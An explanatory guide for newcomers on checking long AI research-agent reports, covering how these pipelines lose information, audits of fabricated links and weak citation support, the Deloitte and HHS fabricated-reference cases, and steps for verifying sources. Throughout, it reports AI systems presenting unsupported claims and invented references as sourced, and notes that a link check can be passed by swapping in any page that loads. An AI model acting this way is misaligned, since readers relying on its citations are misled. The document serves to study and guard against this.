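# How a newcomer to a field can check a long AI-written research report

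## How an AI research report is made and where it can go wrong

A research agent is an AI system that plans a series of web searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer such systems, often under the name "deep research". OpenAI's user guide, *Deep research* (2025), recommends the tool to people who want to get oriented in an unfamiliar field. Many readers of these reports will therefore be newcomers, capable people who don't know the subject well enough to tell a true claim from a plausible false one. (A claim is one statement in the report that could be found true or false.) Newcomers need ways to check the report that don't rely on already knowing the field, and which ways work depends on what can go wrong while the system produces it.

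The following example, including its figures and the paper it cites, is invented. A small-town official with no background in chemistry has to advise the council on whether to change how the town disinfects its water. The official asks a research agent, which returns a 12,000-word report containing 200 claims. One sentence reads: "Replacing chlorine with chloramine lowers trihalomethanes by 60%, which would bring the town's water within the legal limit (Halvorsen, 2019)." Chloramine is a disinfectant that treatment plants make from chlorine and ammonia, and trihalomethanes are by-products that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water. The town's water contains 150 micrograms of trihalomethanes per litre, and the limit is 80. A 60% reduction would leave 60 micrograms, so the council could go ahead. If the true reduction is 25%, about 112 micrograms would remain, and the town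 would have paid for a change that left its water over the limit. The sentence is therefore a key claim, meaning that the reader's decision would change if it were false.

### From question to report

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that research agents increasingly share one loop, in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the user states the desired outcome, can choose websites or files for the system to use, and can edit a proposed research plan before the work begins. The town official's plan might split the question into smaller ones about by-products, the law, other towns' experience and the cost of switching.

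Some products hand these pieces to several agents at once. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a search engine, until it finishes a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one agent that makes the plan, then creates others to search in parallel. A diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* shows another agent just for citations.

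A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent has to request the text of each page separately, so it can cite a page after reading only two lines of it. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research system that independent groups can run on their own machines. The software gathers roughly 100 candidate papers and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. It also records whether it had the full text, the abstract or only a snippet for each citation. Without such a record, a reader can't tell from a bibliography of 100 entries whether the system read every paper or saw 70 of them only as abstracts.

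Next, the system takes notes on its sources. In *MuninAI*, each note has fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, the supporting quotation, the reference and the part of the question it answers. The system then merges its notes. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which reader agents return excerpts, each tagged with its source, and an aggregator combines the excerpts for one task into a mini-report. The orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, looks for gaps and orders more searches. Once it has enough material or reaches its computing limit, it calls a writer agent, which composes the full report from the mini-reports and turns the tags into a bibliography.

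So the agent that writes the sentence about chloramine may never have received Halvorsen's paper. *MuninAI* counts three hops, from quotation to note, from note to section and from section to finished document, and says that each loses information. For example, if the paper reports "an average fall of 25%, and of 60% in August", the note might have "falls of 25% to 60%", the section "up to 60%", and the report "60%". A hurried editor might let each of these cuts pass, but the report now wrongly presents the August figure as the overall fall.

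### Where the errors enter

Some errors occur before there is anything to merge. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge what had gone wrong in the step-by-step logs of several agents. On search tasks, the agents often relied on snippets without opening the page, or stopped before they had enough evidence. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of the 100 tasks in one test set.

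Yu and colleagues also compared two report-writing systems on 100 tasks each. The systems tended to fail in different ways, so a reader who knows one system's usual errors can predict little about another's. Step Deep Research filled gaps with content that its sources did not support in 80 reports, compared with 25 for Open Deep Research. Open Deep Research drifted from the user's question or instructions in 51 reports, compared with 7 for Step Deep Research. Open Deep Research overlooked a contradiction between sources or relied too heavily on one source in 10 reports, and Step Deep Research did so in 23.

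Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors back to the component, or agent, that made them. They used the output of three open-source systems from the top of a public ranking (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions. In the final reports, they looked for sentences whose claims were not stated or implied by any cited source. For each one, they started with the agent that wrote the final text and checked whether the sentence followed from the material that agent had received, and whether the agent had carried over the right citations. If either check failed, they attributed the error to that agent. If both passed, they repeated the checks on the agent that had supplied the material, and continued backwards until they found a fault or reached the raw web page.

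The orchestrator was where 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began, compared with 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's. The rest of MS-Agent's errors began with a separate agent that drafts the chapters.

The 84.7% figure for AI-Q is best read as the share of errors in which the last step, the orchestrator, was at fault, whatever had happened earlier. The tracing runs backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so where the note-taker and the orchestrator both mishandled a sentence, only the orchestrator is counted. The orchestrator was far from the weakest component. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each component's output separately, they found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and in 70.8% of those in the notes it worked from. Not everything in the notes gets into the report, which also helps explain why the orchestrator's share of the errors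 is so high.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, meaning content that the agent's input did not support. The rest were citation errors. In these cases the notes contained the claim, but either they gave no source, or the orchestrator dropped the source or attached only some of the sources the claim needed. For instance, a sentence about Berkshire Hathaway's attitude to its major holdings in 1992 came from a note that linked to the company's shareholder letter, but the link was missing from the final report. A failed citation check alone therefore does not show that a claim is false.

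Errors made earlier in the process are harder to notice. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office had committed to putting its tracking data into joint databases for military and civilian users. None of the pages behind the summary contained this claim. A note-taking agent repeated it and added the links, and the orchestrator softened it to "plans to integrate tracking data". The final sentence sounded moderate and had three links to real articles on the right subject, so a reader who only clicked on the links would have been reassured.

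TrajectoryKit runs all its agents on one small model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Typically, a report gave an exact statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so polish is a poor guide to accuracy.

These numbers come from only twenty questions and three open-source systems, and the judge, also a language model, agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The exact shares probably do not hold for commercial products, but the harm from merging pages appears more general. In AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for excerpts from a single page and 62.0% for summaries that combined several pages. In the other two systems, the components that handled one page at a time also did best. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the raw excerpts instead of the notes, citation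 support rose by about five percentage points. This is modest evidence that merging does harm, since the support figures with and without the change each have a standard error of around four points.

### A ladder of errors

A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) warn against treating "supported by a text" as if it were "supported by scientific consensus", since the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked from a literature with mixed findings. It helps a newcomer to order the possible errors by how much subject knowledge it takes to detect them, starting with those that take the least.

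The table shows how the official's sentence can fail on each rung if everything below that rung is in order. The last column gives a matching error from the taxonomy that Huang and colleagues drew up after a pilot study of real reports. The taxonomy has 22 types of error in three groups: mistakes in collecting evidence, in analysing it and in generalising from it.

| Rung | How the chloramine sentence fails | Type of error and its group |
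|---|---|---|
| 1. The source does not exist | No journal ever published a paper by Halvorsen | Fabricated source (collection) |
| 2. The source exists but is off topic | Halvorsen studied chlorine in swimming pools | Contextual mismatch (collection) |
| 3. The source is on topic but does not support the claim | Halvorsen found an average fall of 25%, and 60% only in August | Numeric distortion (analysis) |
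| 4. The source supports the claim but is wrong, outdated or disputed | Halvorsen did find 60%, then retracted the paper over faulty samples | Out-of-date source (collection) |
| 5. The report omits contrary evidence | Halvorsen's paper stands, but three larger studies, absent from the report, found falls of 20% to 30% | Omitted counter-evidence (collection) |
| 6. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | All the studies agree on 60%, but only for river water, and the town pumps groundwater | Over-scope leap (generalisation) |

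The taxonomy orders errors by the stage of work at which they occur, while the ladder orders them by how hard they are for the reader to find, so the two orders differ. Collection errors appear near both ends of the ladder. The official can expose a made-up paper in minutes but may never learn that the system missed three opposing ones, though both are failures to gather evidence. A rung can also hold more than one type of error. A source can fail to support a claim because the system substituted one measure for another, treated a correlation as a cause or conflated two studies, all of which Huang and colleagues count as errors of analysis.

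The official can check whether Halvorsen's paper exists without knowing any chemistry. Searching for the title and author is usually enough, though a broken link doesn't mean the paper doesn't exist. The title and abstract normally show whether the paper is about drinking water.

Checking whether a source supports the claim takes longer, but much of the work is finding the number in the source and seeing what it measures. Huang and colleagues give a case that the official could have caught this way. A report said the PILLAR trial of an injectable HIV-prevention drug found that 75% of US participants preferred the injection to daily pills, and it cited a company press release that mentions neither the trial nor the figure. Another of their cases is harder to catch. A report on language learners stated that positive emotions went with higher engagement, at a correlation of 0.798, while negative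 emotions reduced participation. The study does contain 0.798, but it treated "achievement emotions" as a single quantity and never separated positive from negative. A reader who only searched the paper for the number would have found it and missed the error, because catching it requires understanding what the study measured.

Above that level, a newcomer can make only partial checks. The official can find a retraction notice or a newer edition without knowing any chemistry, but needs chemistry to recognize a bad sampling method. To check for omissions, the official can search for studies with the opposite result, and finding even one that the report left out proves that something is missing. Finding none proves little, because the official may not know what to look for. For example, someone who has never heard that a change of disinfectant can affect how much lead dissolves from old pipes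 won't think to search for lead.

Overreach sometimes shows in the wording. The taxonomy includes conditional findings stated as absolute ("always improves performance"), qualifiers dropped between the study and the report, and results of one small study presented as general truths. The official can compare the report's sentence with the paper's own conclusion and notice that one concerns river water and the other a town with wells, but would need a chemist to judge whether the difference matters.

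Errors that take this kind of knowledge to catch are not rare. Specialists examined selected claims from 15 reports in their own fields, and 27.0% of the claims lacked support in the wider literature, excluding the false ones that Huang and colleagues had planted as a test. The selection favoured important and doubtful-looking claims, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower. A simple check of the source would have exposed some of the unsupported claims, but others took hours of reading, and specialists who worked alone often got them wrong.

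For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer on whether they check AI output, 75% said they do so at least sometimes, 25% said they compare it with other sources, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only for these reasons will miss errors that are hard to spot. Newcomers to a field also have little knowledge that would prompt them to check.

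## References that do not exist: consultancy reports, a health agency and link audits

A fabricated reference cites a work or page that never existed. It is the easiest error on the ladder for a newcomer to expose, but fabricated references got past a large consultancy, the two governments that paid for its advice, and a US federal department. No one has shown that a research agent wrote any of these documents. Deloitte has admitted using AI on citations in both of its reports. In the American case, a judge only suspected AI use, based on the pattern of errors.

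### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page, A$440,000 report in July 2025. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it. The first he noticed was a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title seemed to be outside her field.

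Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August 2025 a journalist sent a list of errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released the correspondence under freedom-of-information law. Deloitte had cited the Crawford book on five pages of its report, with a publisher, year and page numbers, and a second book under her name on another page. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, though Deloitte gave a journal, volume and page range for it.

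Another entry mixed real and invented details. Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney in a 2024 issue of the *Journal of Social Security Law*. Carney did publish an article in that issue, but under a different title. The citation would have been wrong even with the correct title, because Deloitte used the article to justify design principles for the software, whereas the journalist pointed out that Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal judge. Rudge thought the quotation was worse than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

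Deloitte told Australia's finance department in a letter that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations without telling the department that AI was the cause. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed.

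Deloitte also corrected the references and rewrote the faulty case summary, but said that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. If so, the false references did not support those findings. Rudge called his colleagues' work "tokens of legitimacy" that Deloitte had cited without reading. A reader may therefore learn little from a long bibliography about how the writer reached a conclusion.

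A Canadian case followed in November 2025. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* examined a health-care staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador for C$1.6 million. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* counted at least four non-existent papers in the 526-page document. The Independent's reporters also found real researchers credited with papers they had not worked on, according to Fortune (2025), and some supposed co-authors said they had never worked together. Anyone named on a suspect paper can say in one reply whether they wrote it, even if they are not an expert on the claim it is cited for.

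Deloitte told the press that AI "was not used to write the report" but had supported a small number of research citations. In the same statement, quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the company repeated that the corrections did not affect its findings. But according to Fortune, the report had drawn on the made-up papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte did not say whether the citations that AI had supported were the false ones, so AI is the likely but unconfirmed cause in the Canadian case. CTV News reported that the province's premier promised strict standards for the use of AI in public service. Deloitte's was the second report for the province in which reporters had found fake citations.

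### Seven citations in a US funding notice

Rudge spotted the Crawford book by knowing her field, which a newcomer could not have done. In the American case, a lawyer exposed the nonexistent references by looking them up and needed no medical knowledge to do it.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants now had to teach "body literacy", roughly, understanding how a healthy body works. Hennepin County, one of the counties that lost a grant, sued along with three other plaintiffs. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026) quotes the department's claim that girls who receive this teaching "are much more likely to remain abstinent". HHS cited journal articles to support the claim, and Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, checked the citations one by one.

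Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis by a small news outlet, reports her results. Two of the seven articles did not exist in any journal. Three more had real authors but had never appeared in the journals that HHS named. Those authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, but these did not support the department's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, and HHS had cited it for a point about how adolescents make decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two.

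Talmor's word alone would be weak evidence because she represented people who wanted the policy blocked, but HHS could have refuted her by producing the articles. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) pointed out that the department had not defended them. Judge Christopher Cooper accepted the point, writing that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His remark is an inference from the pattern of errors and does not establish that HHS used AI. The department did not answer press questions about the ruling.

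*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), issued on 19 August 2026, barred HHS from applying the new policy until the court reaches a final decision. The references were only part of the reason. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) quotes Cooper's broader objection to conditions that Congress did not intend or that the department had not reasonably explained. Cooper declined to restore the funding that HHS had already cancelled for more than 50 programmes, because a different court probably has to decide that. The two sides were still arguing in mid-September over whether the department must hold the money back, according to a list of filings kept by Georgetown Law.

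HealthDay also describes an earlier case from 2025, when *The Washington Post* checked the 522 footnotes in a White House report on children's health. It found that several of the cited studies did not exist and that at least 21 links were dead. A link to a real source can fail because the page has moved or closed, so anyone using links to measure fabrication has to distinguish dead links from invented sources.

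### An audit of links in research agents

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a web archive to separate them. They took answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from ten commercial systems. Two were research agents, from Google and OpenAI, and the other eight were ordinary language models with search, which run a single query before they answer. The answers contained about 23,000 links.

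Software requested each address and counted the link as failed if the site did not respond or returned an error, except for an error code that usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. For each failed link, the software looked in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, Rao and colleagues classed the link as dead, meaning that the page had once existed. If the archive had no copy, they classed the link as fabricated.

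The table gives the results for the two agents and three of the search-equipped models.

| System | Links tested | Failed | Fabricated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

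Rao and colleagues pooled the links and found that agents fabricated 10.7% of theirs, compared with 4.8% for search-equipped models. This comparison makes agents in general look worse than the evidence warrants, because almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent. That agent fabricated links far more often than Google's model did with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent, however, had a lower rate than all four of the company's search-equipped models, whose rates ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%.

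Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, so at its fabrication rate a typical report would contain about 15 fabricated links. OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41, of which one or two would be fabricated. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent that combines many pages may blend their addresses into new, plausible ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system to check this.

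A failed link also means different things for different products. About 65% of failed links from OpenAI's agent were dead, meaning they had once led to real pages, compared with about 28% from Google's agent. The four search-equipped OpenAI models had no dead links, so all their failed links counted as fabrications.

The fabrication rates are better read as estimates than as lower bounds, which is how Rao and colleagues describe them, because the method can err in both directions. It counts a real page as fabricated if the archive never copied it. The archive also sometimes stores an error page, which makes an invented address look like a dead one. The method checks addresses rather than works, so a real article with one wrong character in its link would count as a fabrication, although a reader could find it by its title. The systems in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for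 current products may be quite different.

Link failure rates also varied with the subject of the question. Rao and colleagues put 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to three search-equipped models and collected 168,021 links. The share of dead or fabricated links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in health care and medicine.

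Failed links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and consults the archive, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocking, but 89% of a sample of these worked or were merely blocked when checked in a real browser. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, did worse. It called the tool but then kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

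If companies build such a step into their products, working links will be weaker evidence that a report was prepared carefully than they are now. The tool tests only whether a page loads, so a model can pass the test by substituting any page that does.

### Invented works in model answers and published papers

False references don't always contain links, and most of Deloitte's didn't. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. The best model invented 14% of its references and the worst invented 95%. The models looked nothing up and composed the references from patterns in their training data, using real authors' names, likely titles and well-known venues. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent invents references when it copies them from pages it has found. They are more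 relevant when a system has part of a reference and fills in the rest from memory, which may be what happened when Deloitte used AI for "completing" citations.

Xu and colleagues wrote software that checks whether a cited work exists by searching for its title in a computer science index, then Google Scholar, then the open web. If nothing matches, the software checks whether it misread the reference and tries again. It accepts a match when the titles are at least 90% similar, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. Almost all references in real papers passed, while about half of those from the models failed.

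Xu and colleagues then ran the software on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers. About 70% of the flagged references had therefore failed several automated searches but were not confirmed as invalid. A newcomer who can't find a reference in one search has even weaker evidence that it is invalid.

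In 2025, 1.61% of papers had an invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. People made up or garbled references before they had language models, and some of the errors spread as authors copied references from one another. A reference that does not exist is good evidence of carelessness, but on its own it does not show whether AI or a person caused the error.

Peer review may not catch these errors. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Among the authors surveyed, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers said they do not examine references thoroughly. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with invalid references appearing in papers published at selective conferences.

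Medical papers also contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in a letter to *The Lancet*. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Review articles, which summarise a field and are a natural starting point for newcomers, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

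Fabricated references are still rare. Topaz and colleagues found 4,406 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 22,000. A reader who commented on the article calculated that the audit had left out about 25 million references without a working identifier, so the true number could be higher. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said that the letter gave too little detail about the AI system that separated fabrications from formatting errors. Topaz's group had validated the system on 500 records. Even if the count is several times too low, a reference in a published medical paper is far more likely to be real than a link from either agent in Rao and colleagues' audit.

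### Checking whether a source exists

The town official from the earlier example wants to know whether "Halvorsen, 2019" is real. The steps below are listed roughly from quickest to slowest, and the official can stop after finding the paper itself.

1. Open the link. If a page loads, compare its title, author and year with those in the report, since a working link may lead to something else. If it doesn't load, go on to the next step.
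2. Search for the exact title in quotation marks, first in a general search engine and then in a scholarly one such as Google Scholar. If that finds nothing, repeat the search without quotation marks and add the author's name, in case the report has a word wrong. Make sure that the result is the work itself and not another document that cites it, because authors copy false references from one another.
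3. Look up the DOI, a permanent code that publishers give to articles and some books, on the DOI system's own website. The code should lead to a record with the same title. One of Retraction Watch's commenters listed nine references in a materials science paper whose codes looked normal and led nowhere. Many genuine books and government reports have no DOI, so its absence means little.
4. Check the author's publication list, which is often on a university page, and the contents of the journal issue that the report names. This would have exposed the three misplaced articles in the HHS notices, and it would have turned up Carney's article under its real title. For a key claim, it is worth writing to the author.
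5. Paste the failed address into a web archive such as the Wayback Machine. A stored copy proves that the page existed and usually lets the official read it. If there is no copy, the question stays open.

Genuine references can fail some of these steps. Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article clicked the Google Scholar links for the ten references in the *Lancet* letter itself, and two returned no match. But a journal article from 2019 that is missing from the named issue, the author's list and every search almost certainly does not exist.

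The official should then treat the sentence about chloramine as having no source. It may still be true, and a search for the claim itself may find a real study. Until it does, the official should leave the 60% figure out of the advice to the council.

Journal editors disagree about how far one fabricated reference should count against the rest of a document. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, argued alongside the *Lancet* letter that any paper containing one should be withdrawn. Topaz would withdraw only papers whose conclusions depend on the false references. He noted that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, many of them probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool gave them. His test suits a reader with a decision to make, because a false reference behind a key claim removes the support for the decision, while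 one behind a passing remark is mainly a reason to check more of the other references.

Passing the check shows only that the work exists, not that the agent read it or that it supports the claim. Even where Talmor could trace a real article cited in the HHS notices, the article did not support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called wholly invented citations the "tip of the iceberg" and said the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. The check also misses claims that have no citation. HHS wanted teachers to tell young men how repeated arousal may affect brain development but, according to Hennepin County, cited nothing to support this.

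## Real sources that do not say what the report claims: an audit of 14 models

A reader who clicks a citation in an AI-written report will usually reach a working page on the right subject, but that page is much less certain to support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how often cited pages support the claims for 14 language models. They call their main test a fact check, but it measures citation support, meaning whether the cited source states or implies the claim.

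Each model worked as a research agent, searching the web and writing a report with links. Software then split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. Every pair went through three pass-or-fail tests:

1. The link works if the page loads.
2. The page is relevant if it covers the same topic as the sentence. A language model acting as judge decides this.
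3. The page supports the claim if it backs the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A judge model decides this too. It fails the pair if the page contradicts the facts, lacks them or leaves the matter uncertain.

The table shows seven of the eleven commercial models, including the best and the worst on support.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
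| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All eleven cited working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the cited pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. At those rates, if the town official's report had a citation for each of its 200 claims, between 46 and 122 claims would not be supported by the page cited. The three open models in the audit mostly failed at an earlier stage, producing a report with usable citations on only 17% to 40% of questions.

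Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat its successor by 23 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, beat every model from OpenAI and Google. The models with the most citations tended to have the least support from their sources. GPT-5 Mini, for example, produced 1,272 cited statements and came last among the commercial models.

Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but some of their percentages fit a smaller number. For example, they report that one model produced a cited report on 83.3% of questions and another on 96.7%. These match 25 and 29 out of 30, rounded, but no whole number out of 130 gives either percentage. Each model may therefore have answered as few as 30 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

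### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the models with different limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches, that the agent could make for a report. The table shows the share of citations that were supported at each limit.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
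| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still find suitable pages when they search more, but mix up facts from different pages when they write. This agrees with Hirsch and colleagues' finding that, inside one agent, summaries of several pages contained far more mistakes than excerpts from a single page.

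The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. An agent with two tool calls can read very little, so it probably writes a short report of plain claims taken almost directly from a page or two, while an agent with 150 calls attempts comparisons and totals that no single page contains. The number of supported citations can also rise while their share falls, since the longer report may have many more citations.

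The samples may also be small. At a limit of 50 calls, 98.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's links worked and 61.2% of its citations had support, which would match 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. With so few citations, chance alone could easily move the support rate by seven points. The same model scored 54.2% in the main test, lower than at any point in the table above, so the choice of questions also seems to matter. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be due to chance, but more than half of it came between 2 and 10 calls, and almost any real research agent would make more than 10.

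The official should expect a long report with many sources to need more checking, but should not ask for less research on these grounds. A system that reads two pages will miss most of the studies that disagree with those pages.

### How strict the judge was

The audit probably understates how often sources support the claims, partly because of how its software assigns citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. Suppose the official's report says in three sentences, with one citation to Halvorsen at the end, that chloramine is a weaker disinfectant than chlorine, that many towns have adopted it, and that it lowers trihalomethanes by 60%. If Halvorsen's paper contains only the last point, the passage scores one out of three. Even if the citation was meant only for the last sentence,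 the first two have no source, and the official can't tell which sentences it was meant to cover.

Another possible reason is that the support judge did not see the whole page. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support judge, but in their outline of the procedure, both judges receive the same stored text. If the limit applied to both, the support judge would have counted a finding on page 12 of a long document as absent. A follow-up from the same company prints both judges' prompts and mentions no limit for either, so it does not settle the question.

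The follow-up paper, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), tested how well such judges work. Leung and colleagues compiled one long report on a wide range of topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models proposed what the correct verdict should be for each of 624 pairs of claim and source, and a person reviewed all the verdicts. Eight models then judged the pairs, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the crudest, such as a claim turned into its opposite. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

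A rough calculation shows how much the judge's errors could matter. Let *s* be the true share of citations that are supported, *f* the share of supported citations that the judge wrongly rejects, and *p* the share of unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. The measured share is then *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*p*. Claude Opus 4.5's measured share was 76.8%, so the judge can't have rejected more than about 23% of its supported citations, even if all its citations were supported. If *f* were 20% and *p* were 10% for every model, the true shares would be about 95% for Claude Opus 4.5, 54% for GPT-5.4 and 41% for GPT-5 Mini. An overly strict judge could therefore explain most of the best model's failures but few of the worst model's.

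These error rates are assumptions. Leung and colleagues used a single document, which they designed to be difficult. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

### Why other tests give different scores

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) got much higher figures from 100 research tasks written by specialists. They tested four commercial research agents in spring 2025 and found support for 78.0% of citations from OpenAI's agent, 81.4% from Google's, 83.6% from Grok's and 90.2% from Perplexity's. Two Claude models with ordinary search reached 94%. Rao and colleagues summarise the results as 78% to 94%, but this range leaves out three of Perplexity's search models that scored lower, two of them at 39% and 49%.

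Both groups had a judge model compare each claim with a page, but they counted differently. Du and colleagues used a model to extract the statements that a report links to each web address, and they did not apply a citation to every uncited sentence before it. They also merged statements that repeated the same fact from the same page. Their judge checked whether the page gave enough evidence for the statement, and it apparently rejected good citations less often than the other group's judge. On 100 pairs, it agreed with people on 96% of the supported statements and 92% of the unsupported ones.

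Du and colleagues then calculated a percentage for each report and averaged those percentages, so a report with few citations counted as much as one with many. Suppose one report has two citations, both supported, and another has 100, of which 50 are supported. The average is 75%, although only 52 of the 102 citations (51%) are supported. Du and colleagues also tested finished products from 2025, while Onweller and colleagues put newer models into their own agent.

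Scores also change with the questions. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the same 100 tasks to be longer and more specific and applied the same citation measure. Google's agent fell from 81% to 57% and OpenAI's from 78% to 66%, though the product versions may have changed in the meantime.

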